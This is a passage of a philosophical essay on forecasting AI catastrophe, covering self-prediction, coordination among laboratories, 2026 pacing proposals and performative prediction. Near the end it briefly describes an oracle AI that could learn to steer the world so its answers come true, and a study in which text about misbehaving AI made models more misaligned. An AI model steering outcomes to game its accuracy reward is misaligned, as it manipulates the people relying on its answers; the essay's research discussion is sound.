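Having more options makes her prediction of her own choice harder to infer from her overall figure, but not always impossible. Suppose she could also proceed under outside supervision, with a risk of 7%. An overall figure of 10% would then be compatible with any chance from 60% to 75% that she proceeds without supervision. Readers could still tell that she thought she was more likely than not to choose the most dangerous option.

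If she has to satisfy everyone, her best option is probably to publish the table and let someone else forecast her decision. She might say that the risk is 12% if the laboratory proceeds and 4% if it waits, and that an independent forecasting team puts the chance of its proceeding at 75%. Readers who trust the team can calculate the overall risk of 10%, and those who don't can replace the 75% with their own estimate. Levi would have no reason to object, since the 75% is the team's credence and not hers.

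## Probabilities of what one's own group will do

The laboratory director has so far decided alone, which is rare in AI. Boards vote on large training runs, legislators vote on laws, and a negotiator can agree only to what the other side accepts. Someone who shares a decision can predict what the others will do, decide her own part, or join the others in asking what they should do together.

Predicting what the other members of one's group will do is ordinary forecasting, and neither Spohn nor Levi objected to it. *Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with Indeterminate Probabilities* (Liu, 2013) gives each player in a game probabilities for the other players' actions but none for her own. Many game theorists instead give every player a probability for each complete description of how the game might go, which implies a probability for what she herself will do. Liu, who later worked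 with Price, thinks such probabilities can belong only to an observer who isn't playing.

### One vote among seven

Suppose the director sits on a board of seven that decides by majority, and she thinks each of her six colleagues has an independent 80% chance of voting to proceed. There is a 90% chance that at least four of them vote to proceed, so that the board proceeds whatever she does, and an 8% chance that they split three against three, so that her vote decides. The board therefore has a 90% chance of proceeding if she votes against and a 98% chance if she votes in favour.

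She can say "we'll very probably proceed" before she decides how to vote, because it is true whichever way she votes. If the risk of catastrophe is 12% when the laboratory proceeds and 4% when it waits, her vote raises the overall risk only from 11.2% if she votes to wait to 11.9% if she votes to proceed. If each colleague were equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie among them would be 31%, so her vote would change the risk by 2.5 percentage points.

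Both calculations leave out persuasion. Directors talk before they vote, and a director who could win over two colleagues would have far more influence than her one vote gives her. If she treats their votes as fixed, she may underestimate what she can do.

### Three laboratories

Rival companies don't vote together at all. Suppose three laboratories could each train a dangerous model. With invented figures, the risk of catastrophe is 4% if all three wait and 12% if any of them proceeds. One laboratory thinks there is a 30% chance that both of the others will wait. If it proceeds, the risk is 12%. If it waits, the risk is

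0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 12% = 9.6%

Its own choice moves the risk by 2.4 points, while the three together can move it by 8. A single laboratory's influence is always 8 points multiplied by the chance that the other two both wait:

| Chance that both others wait | Risk if this laboratory waits | Risk if it proceeds | Difference its choice makes | Difference all three can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 12% | nothing | 8 points |
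| 10% | 11.2% | 12% | 0.8 points | 8 points |
| 30% | 9.6% | 12% | 2.4 points | 8 points |
| 60% | 7.2% | 12% | 4.8 points | 8 points |
| 100% | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 8 points |

If all three proceed, each can truthfully say that waiting alone would have changed nothing, even though they could have cut the risk by two thirds by all waiting. The philosopher Derek Parfit described this pattern in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter leaves him worse off than he would have been anyway, but together they harm him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

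A laboratory does need the 30% to decide what it will do itself. Suppose each laboratory's directors would accept up to 3 extra percentage points of risk to go ahead. If they put the chance at 30%, proceeding adds 2.4 points, so they proceed, but if they put it at 40%, proceeding adds 3.2 points, so they wait. If all three laboratories reason this way, the risk is 12% when they all put the chance at 30% and 4% when they all put it at 40%, even though their values are the same in both cases.

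If the three could decide as a group, they would not need the 30% probability, because whether two of them wait would be part of their decision. For the group, this probability would be an option-credence. A delegate at a joint meeting may be right to predict that the group will probably fail to agree, but that prediction is not a reason to vote against the agreement.

Trust among the three laboratories isn't always enough to make them wait. If the directors of each would accept 9 extra percentage points of risk to be the only laboratory ahead, each laboratory would proceed even when certain that the other two would wait. The three would then need an enforceable agreement.

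### Whether a group can forecast itself

Hájek thinks the crowding-out thesis should apply to groups if it applies to anyone, since people regard groups as agents that deliberate and often credit them with beliefs. But he finds it "especially implausible" for groups, perhaps partly because they have no experiences. He is answering the argument that nobody can take an insider's and an outsider's view of herself at once, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as both a duck and a rabbit at once. A company has no experience of seeing itself either way, so it doesn't have this difficulty.

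Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), treat a group as an agent if it forms views about the world and acts on them to pursue its goals. They show that the group's views can't always be those of the majority. Suppose three directors agree to wait if and only if the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate. One director accepts both claims. Another thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are adequate, and the third thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model is harmless. A majority accepts each claim, but only the first director votes to wait. The company needs some procedure for forming its views, and those views may differ from what most of its directors think.

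On this account, a company can easily assign a probability to its own pending choice. For example, its forecasters might put the chance of proceeding at 75%, and its finance department might use that figure to order chips and hire staff while the board is still deliberating. Rabinowicz suggests that one part of the mind predicts while another chooses. In such a company different people literally do these two jobs, so Liu and Price's reason for thinking that a person can't do both at once doesn't apply.

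Hájek's remark is therefore convincing as a claim about what credences a group can have, but it doesn't answer Levi, whose argument doesn't depend on what deliberation feels like. Levi would still tell the board that the 75% is useless for deciding whether to proceed.

Three competing laboratories are not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, because they have no common procedure for forming views or making decisions.

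### Doing one's part

People can act together without forming a group agent. Michael Bratman, in *Shared Agency* (2014), holds that two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, partly by way of the other's intention, their plans fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. David Velleman objected that nobody can intend what isn't hers to settle, and whether *we* paint the house depends on you as well as me. Bratman replied that I can intend that we paint it if I can reasonably predict that you will join in, partly because of my intention.

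A laboratory head who puts the chance of both rivals waiting at 30% falls short of this, so she can't yet intend that all three wait, though she can hope for it and try to bring it about. Velleman's own solution was for people to exchange commitments of the form "I will if you will". But if each laboratory promises to wait if the others do, they all keep their promises whether everyone waits or nobody does.

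Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden tried to explain how members of a group could decide what to do without predicting each other's choices. In a game called Hi-Lo, two people separately choose Hi or Lo. Each gets 10 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing otherwise. Hi is the obvious choice, but under standard theory a player should choose it only if she thinks the other player has more than a 1 in 11 chance of choosing it. The other player's choice depends in turn on what he expects her to do. In what Bacharach and Sugden call team reasoning, each player asks "What should *we* do?", sees that the best answer is for both to choose Hi, and so chooses Hi.

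If the laboratories reasoned this way, all three would wait. But Sugden thought people need some assurance that the others are reasoning as a team too, and Bacharach allowed for the chance that some aren't. Suppose each rival has a 70% chance of reasoning as a team, and otherwise proceeds. The chance that both wait is then 49%, so a laboratory lowers the risk by 3.9 points if it waits, which is enough for directors who would wait for a 3-point reduction. If the chance for each rival is only 50%, waiting lowers the risk by 2 points, which isn't enough. A laboratory that reasons as a team can predict what rivals who do the same will conclude, but it still has to guess whether its rivals reason that way.

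### "If we don't build it, others will"

AI companies often justify carrying on by guessing that others would do so even if they stopped. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems able to design their own successors could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. But according to Lawfare, the company thought that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world time to deliberate. Lawfare agreed that a lone pause would accomplish little. In July 2026, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" in a comment accompanying *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies.

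The prediction that others will build it anyway is an incomplete argument for building, because they might build it later or more safely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a rival building the same thing two years later wouldn't necessarily cancel out the benefit of waiting.

The argument is strongest when the replacement would be worse. Bernard Williams gave the classic case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because what George himself does matters as well as what results. George's case is simpler than Anthropic's, since the other chemist's zeal doesn't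 depend on what George does, whereas AI companies react to one another.

The prediction is good evidence only about rivals who would go ahead regardless. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause in AI experiments, but the call "was not heeded", according to the institute's *Statement* (2026). That failure is weak evidence about what companies would do now, because in 2023 they had not yet seen their own agents attack other firms' systems. Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from such weak models.

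Rivals' present speed may also be partly a response to the company making the prediction. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that Chinese laboratories train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. If so, slower progress at American laboratories would slow them too. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, Chinese firms catch up because the United States fails to close loopholes in their access to computing power, so predicting that "China will build it" partly means predicting American policy.

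Three laboratories may each proceed because they expect the other two to. If the other two really would proceed whatever one laboratory did, that laboratory can't fairly be blamed for failing to prevent the catastrophe. But the three together can't excuse themselves by saying that others would have done it, because those others are members of the same group.

OpenAI's clause about competitors shows how this could work in practice. Before it relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival's release, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible for a single company, but in the three-laboratory example the risk reaches 12% as soon as one laboratory proceeds, so the other two can then proceed and truthfully report that they added no risk. If the first proceeded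 only because it expected the others to, its prediction helped bring about the outcome it predicted.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that rivals won't stop can also be self-fulfilling, but it isn't false once enough rivals hold it.

### The proposals of 2026 for slowing together

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which they said the world doesn't yet have. They did not ask any company to slow down. In the terms of the example, they wanted to make it possible for everyone to wait together. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.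 Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. Without it, a laboratory willing to wait may put the chance of others waiting at 30% simply because it has never heard them say they would.

Amodei also signed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting training. The plan has three steps. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first, which is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

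The evaluators would contribute to joint slowing mainly by letting rivals see, rather than guess, whether Anthropic is holding back. Amodei wants even stronger checks on China. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) quotes him as saying that any agreement must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not be militarily disastrous. He treats China like the laboratory that would proceed even if it were certain that the others would wait.

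*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised within hours to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk agreed in three words. President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". By November, however, evaluators were at work inside Anthropic and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anyone who forecast in August that nobody would follow Anthropic's lead would have been wrong about evaluators. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by holding back a model, so Altman's promise is little evidence of whether OpenAI would wait.

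In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, limit how far AI could be used to improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. A law would bind every American laboratory, so none would have to estimate whether its domestic rivals would take the same measures. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do.

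Even so, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling a pause infeasible is a prediction that others would refuse to join it. One of Amodei's reasons for calling it undesirable, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, also assumes that those states would keep building it. The other reasons, AI's benefits and the belief that it can be built safely, would still apply if every country agreed to stop. Better forecasts of China's behaviour would therefore settle only part of the disagreement between Amodei and people who want a full pause.

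Critics doubt that Anthropic is the right company to lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. The essay Karpf is answering compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that supervisors work in banks only because governments require it. Karpf also argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's engineers earn will end up applying for jobs there, and that if the industry pays them as much as the engineers, they will depend on it. If Karpf is right, the evaluators' reports shouldn't make rivals much more confident that Anthropic is holding back. The objection is serious for a voluntary scheme but less so for the November plan, which would require evaluators by law.

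Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but objects to the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a leading company's good safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks even the best of these practices are far from good enough, and that Anthropic speeds up its rivals by staying in front. Amodei concedes that a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. So how much Anthropic lowers the risk by leading depends on how much its rivals copy its caution compared with its speed, and nobody has measured how much they copy either.

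Ronacher objects that only two companies currently matter, Anthropic and OpenAI, and doesn't want a few American corporations deciding for everyone. But if there are only two, they would find it easier to wait together. Suppose each rival has a 55% chance of waiting, independently of the others, and the risk falls by 8 points only if every laboratory waits. A laboratory with two rivals has a 30% chance that both wait, so its own decision to wait lowers the risk by an average of 2.4 points. With one rival, the chance is 55% and the average reduction is 4.4 points.

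### Kennedy's odds of war

National leaders gave odds on disasters they could help prevent long before AI. In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island. Kennedy later said that the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war had seemed to him "between one out of three and even", according to the biography *Kennedy* (1965) by Theodore Sorensen, his adviser and speechwriter.

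Sorensen doesn't record what Kennedy was assuming about his own next steps. Kennedy may have meant the risk if the United States kept to its present course, with the blockade in place and the missiles still in Cuba. That would be a conditional probability, and Levi would not object to it.

He may instead have been averaging over all the actions he might still take. Suppose, with invented figures, that war was 70% likely if he attacked Cuba and 10% likely if he offered to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange. An overall risk between one third and one half would imply that he gave himself a 39% to 67% chance of attacking. According to the crowding-out thesis, he could not have had such a credence while still deciding whether to attack.

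Sorensen's wording also suggests that Kennedy may have been predicting only what the Soviets would do. But the Soviets were waiting to see what Kennedy did. On 27 October, the president's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Because the Kennedys kept the assurance secret, the first readers of Sorensen's figure didn't know about one of the main things the president had done to lower the odds.

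McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later judged that the risk of nuclear war had been small, because both leaders were prudent and in firm control. His judgement isn't directly comparable with Kennedy's, which also covered a war begun without nuclear weapons. But Bundy openly relied on a prediction of how Kennedy would behave, and Kennedy may not have predicted his own behaviour.

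## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Kennedy gave his odds of war after the missile crisis, when they could no longer affect it, but Hubinger published his odds of AI catastrophe while the decisions that will settle the matter were still open. If a warning like his leads governments to regulate AI and companies to slow down, the risk falls and his figure turns out too high. If it convinces rivals that someone will soon build an enormously powerful technology and that they should build it first, the risk may rise. So a forecaster with a large audience can't tell which number is right until she works out how people will react to it.

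According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. That forecast is self-fulfilling. A self-defeating forecast makes the event less likely, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers fill it. Disaster forecasts are usually meant to be self-defeating. A flood warning, for example, does the most good if the town builds dikes in time to keep the water out.

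Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on the audience. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers looking for an empty road are hermits. A laboratory that proceeds because it expects its rivals to proceed is a tracker. People who take precautions only when nobody else seems to be dealing with a danger are hermits.

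### Announcements that stay true

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public prediction could come true even though people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election polls that year. All three found that there is always an accurate prediction to announce if the outcome changes without jumps as the announced number changes.

The proof for a single probability can be drawn in a square, with the announced probability running from 0 to 100% along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows how people react. Any such curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so if it is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Mathematicians call the meeting point a fixed point.

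Suppose, with invented figures, that announcing a risk of p makes the resulting risk of catastrophe 0.16 − 0.6p. (This works for announcements up to about 27%, where the risk reaches zero.)

| Announced risk | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 16% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 4% |

An announced probability p is accurate only if p = 0.16 − 0.6p, which gives p = 10%. If a researcher calculates 16% by assuming that nobody will react, publishing it lowers the risk to 6.4%. If she then corrects her forecast to 6.4%, people relax and the risk rises to 12.2%. Further corrections bring the risk to 8.7%, then 10.8%, gradually approaching 10%.

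She couldn't find the accurate number by correcting her mistakes if people reacted much more strongly. If the resulting risk were 0.26 − 1.6p, 10% would still be the only accurate announcement, but a forecaster who started at 12% would go to 6.8%, then 15.1%, then 1.8%. With an AI catastrophe she can't even see her mistakes, because nobody observes the resulting risk. She has to work out the reaction in advance, which, Palacio-Vera points out, includes knowing how far people will believe her. If they reacted half as strongly as in the table, the accurate announcement would be 12.3%, and if they ignored her it would be 16%.

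Several different forecasts of the same event can also be accurate, if publishing a forecast changes the event's probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once printed, because depositors react to what the newspaper says. On accuracy alone, the editor has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, but the bank's customers would strongly prefer 10%.

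If the reaction to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to announce. Suppose a government will impose strict controls if a respected forecaster puts the risk at 10% or more, and will otherwise do nothing. Suppose also that the risk is 5% with the controls and 15% without them. Any announcement below 10% is then too low, because the government does nothing and the risk is 15%, and any announcement of 10% or more is too high, because the controls reduce the risk to 5%.

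It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. A single government that either passes a law or doesn't can produce a jump, whereas thousands of people who each respond at a slightly different point produce a nearly smooth curve. The forecaster's uncertainty about the government's threshold can also smooth the curve. If she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%, then announcing 10% gives an even chance of controls. Her estimate of the risk is then 10%, halfway between 15% without controls and 5% with them. But smoothness in the underlying economy doesn't always help. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

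Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around jumps by randomising the forecast. In the threshold example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 9.9% and 10.1%. Her announcements would average 10%, and so would the risk, which would be 15% half the time and 5% the other half. She would count as accurate under any test too coarse to tell 9.9% from 10.1%. This is useful to a hospital that makes thousands of forecasts about patients, but it does little for someone forecasting the end of humanity, who makes one announcement and is wrong whichever way the coin lands.

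### When accuracy pays for steering

Machine-learning researchers call this subject performative prediction. Its central idea is that a predictive model is *performatively stable* if, once people have reacted to its use, no other model would predict the resulting data better. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on fresh data leads to a stable one if the reaction is mild enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. For a single number under squared error, "mild enough" means that a one-point change in the announcement moves the outcome by less than a point, which is why the corrections converged in one example above and diverged in the other.

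A stable model isn't always the most accurate one available, because a different model might have changed the world in ways that made it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe. They distinguish *learning*, fitting the world as it is, from *steering*, pushing the world towards something the model predicts well. Perdomo later showed that a forecaster can pass every such test of whether forecasts match outcomes and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

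A forecast's effect on the outcome matters when forecasters are rewarded for accuracy. The usual way to reward them is with a scoring rule, which is "proper" if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports what she believes. The Brier score, for example, penalizes her by the square of the difference between her probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect what they predict.

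Oesterheld and colleagues dropped that assumption. They showed that for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which the only accurate announcement doesn't earn the best score, and that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring announcement is almost never accurate. In the example with a risk of 0.16 − 0.6p, a forecaster who announces 10% is accurate and has an expected fine of 0.090. If she announces 21%, the risk falls to about 3.4%, so she overstates it sixfold, but her score improves because her expected fine falls to 0.064.

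In that case the rule happens to reward her for making the world safer. Now suppose she is forecasting whether two countries will race to build superintelligence, and the chance of a race is 20% plus 0.7 times whatever she announces. The accurate announcement is 67%, with an expected fine of 0.22. If she declares a race certain, its chance rises to 90% and her expected fine falls to 0.10. A rare catastrophe and a nearly certain race are both easy to predict, and a commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster is rewarded for making the outcome more predictable as well as for being accurate.

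The known remedies are partial. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed scoring rules that keep the error arbitrarily small, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But such rules might require paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small. In the group's simulations of simple invented worlds, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Prediction markets do better if no single trader has much weight, since nobody then gains much by steering the outcome. In a model that allows for audits, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to steer.

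After human extinction, nobody could penalize a forecaster for being wrong, so the incentive to make one's own forecasts come true has little direct bearing on p(doom). It matters more for forecasts that people can check, such as those about AI races, laws and accidents, and for AI systems trained to forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues were considering proposals for an "oracle" AI, meant to be safe because it only answers questions. If its training rewarded accurate answers, it could learn to give answers that change the world in ways that make them accurate.

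### Do warnings about AI defeat or fulfil themselves?

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is the best-known defender of the view that forecasts of AI catastrophe defeat themselves by prompting people to prevent it. Lex Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10% in a podcast interview with Pichai and asked for his. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) dates the interview to 5 June 2025. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai gave no number but said that if p(doom) is really high, all of humanity will at some point unite to lower it, so "there is a self-modulating aspect". He thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but had faith that people would rise to meet it.

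Pichai's underlying risk is like the table's 16%, which results if nobody is alarmed, and his optimism is about the lower figure after people react. The reasoning is coherent, but people react to the risk they believe in, so a high risk that experts play down provokes no response. The response he expects "at some point" may also come too late, and he said in the same answer that organising all of humanity is very tough. He is also one of the people whose response he is counting on. If the heads of AI companies all relax because they expect everyone else to deal with the danger, they are behaving as hermits, and the modulation fails.

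The opposite worry is that talk of a race makes laboratories and governments behave as trackers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story is widely believed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that American policymakers routinely cite the race as a reason for light regulation, which would raise the risk whether or not China joined in.

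One precedent is the "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that Kennedy campaigned on in 1960. According to The Washington Post's *Decoupling the U.S. from China would backfire*, alarmists had predicted 200 or more Soviet intercontinental missiles, but there were four. The United States built up its own missiles during those years anyway. The Soviet Union later acquired a large force too, but might have done so without the American buildup.

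Predictions of doom could also attract people to building AI. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* suggests that some engineers who hear that AI may kill everyone conclude that building it is fascinating or inevitable. It cites Sam Altman's opinion that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, did more than anyone to accelerate the technology. This is only Altman's impression, and he leads a company that benefited from the acceleration.

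Direct evidence for any of these effects is thin. One experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 members of an online channel for people interested in AI risk to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being a president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough. The results tentatively suggest that imagining this scenario raised the estimates, which fits Pichai's view better than the opposite one. But the sample was small and the participants only gave opinions. Polls and results are plentiful for elections, but even there, researchers still dispute whether early leaders normally gain or lose support, according to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*.

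Nobody can say how much Hubinger's 10% estimate contributed to what followed. Anthropic's outside evaluators and the White House accord came after the statement, but *Pacing the Frontier* and OpenAI's August pause came before it and pushed in the same direction.

The firmest experimental result concerns language models, which learn from text that includes many predictions of AI turning against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. Pessimistic writing about AI can therefore help bring about what it describes, even if no human reader reacts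 to it. However, these models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the experiment varied descriptions of how AI behaves, not published probabilities of catastrophe.

### What to say when people will listen

A forecaster who expects to be heard should estimate what the risk would be after each statement she might make, and then publish a number that will still be right once people have reacted to it. In the first example that is 10%. She should also state the reaction she is assuming, for example by writing "about 10%, down from 16% because I expect warnings like this to have some effect". Otherwise readers may think that 10% is the risk if they do nothing. Readers will also react to this explanation, so she has to allow for that too.

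She will be tempted to announce a higher figure. Announcing 20% would cut the risk to 4%, and a reduction of six percentage points in extinction risk is an enormous amount to give up for accuracy. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this kind of effect helps explain why experts make dire predictions, and notes that climate scientists tend to be more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. But exaggeration works only while listeners think she is reporting what she believes. Once they start to discount her figures, her honest warnings lose force too. She can press for action without misleading anyone by giving both the risk if action is taken and the risk if it isn't.

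Giving a separate figure for each government response also helps when no single number is accurate. In the threshold case, "15% if the government does nothing and 5% if it imposes controls" is true whatever the government does. When several numbers would be accurate, as with the bank run, the forecaster can honestly publish the least harmful one.

The forecaster still has a credence. In the threshold case, her credence in a catastrophe is 5% if she has announced 12%, and 15% if she has announced 8%. She could record the right figure privately, but publishing it would make it wrong. Levi's director has no figure to record, even privately, while she is deciding whether to proceed. Making her decision would give her one, but making a decision wouldn't help the forecaster.

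Choosing what to announce is a decision, so Levi would also rule out the forecaster having a credence about which number she will choose. She doesn't need one, because she arrived at 10% using only the risk of catastrophe given each possible announcement. Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs are different because they come true through the believer's own decision, without an audience.

An outside forecaster who publishes a probability of AI catastrophe has to allow for how the audience will react to it. The head of a laboratory who tells the same audience "about 10%" while still deciding whether to proceed also has to allow for their own decision.

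## How official forecasters treat outcomes that policy decides

Governments have long employed people to forecast things those governments control, such as deficits, inflation and carbon emissions. Most of these forecasters choose a baseline, a course of policy that the forecast holds fixed, and work out what would follow from it, rather than trying to predict what the government will decide. Institutions choose very different baselines, so what readers can infer from a forecast depends on its baseline.

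### Budgets under laws that Congress may change

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal spending, revenue and debt over the coming decade for the Congress that will decide them. CBO aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes, but it "takes existing law as it stands" and doesn't guess how Congress might change it. So CBO says its baseline projections "are not intended to predict budgetary or economic outcomes".

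The 2017 tax cuts show how much a baseline can differ from a forecast. According to the Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline*, the September 2020 projections were based on those cuts expiring in 2025, as the law then provided. Congress extended most of them in July 2025. Anyone who read the 2020 baseline as a prediction would have expected far too much revenue from 2026 onwards.

CBO has a good reason to ignore what Congress will probably do. Suppose that extending a tax cut costs $3 trillion and that CBO thinks Congress is 90% likely to extend it. A baseline that averaged over the decision would already include $2.7 trillion of the cost, so the bill would appear to add only $0.3 trillion. The more likely a bill was to pass, the cheaper it would look to the people voting on it. Like Levi, CBO keeps the probability of the choice out of the figures the chooser uses, though for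 an accounting reason.

The choice of baseline can still decide an argument. In June 2025, Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a baseline in which the expiring cuts continued. Without changing its view of the bill's effects, CBO estimated that the Senate's version would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with current law, but reduce them by about $0.5 trillion compared with the senators' baseline.

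"No change in policy" can mean that legislators do nothing, or that they do what they usually do. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget points out in *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* that CBO's current-law baseline differs from what would happen if Congress passed no new laws. Without new laws, most agencies would run out of money within a year or so, but CBO has to assume that their funding continues.

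### Interest rates that the forecaster sets

Central banks have a harder problem, because the people who publish the inflation forecast also set the interest rate that affects it. Sweden's Riksbank has tried three solutions. It assumed a constant rate until 2005, then the rate that financial markets expected, and since 2007 it has published the path that it expects to follow itself. A forecast of inflation above the target means something different in each case:

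| What the bank assumes about its own rate | What a forecast of inflation above target suggests |
|---|---|
| The rate stays where it is | The bank will probably have to raise it |
| The rate follows market expectations | The bank thinks markets expect too low a rate |
| The rate follows the bank's own planned path | The bank will put up with the extra inflation for a while |

In November 2022 the Bank of England published two of these versions together. It had just raised its rate to 3%, and markets expected the rate to reach about 5.25% the following year. On the markets' path, the Bank projected inflation of 1.4% in two years and zero in three. With the rate held at 3%, it projected 2.2% and 0.8%. Its target is 2%, so readers could infer that it thought the markets' path was too steep, and the governor, Andrew Bailey, said so that day.

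The Bank then raised its rate to 5.25% anyway, because inflation was more persistent than it had expected. In late 2024 inflation was about 2.5%, rather than the 1.4% it had forecast. Rates had roughly followed the markets' path, as the Bank had assumed, so its main error was about the economy.

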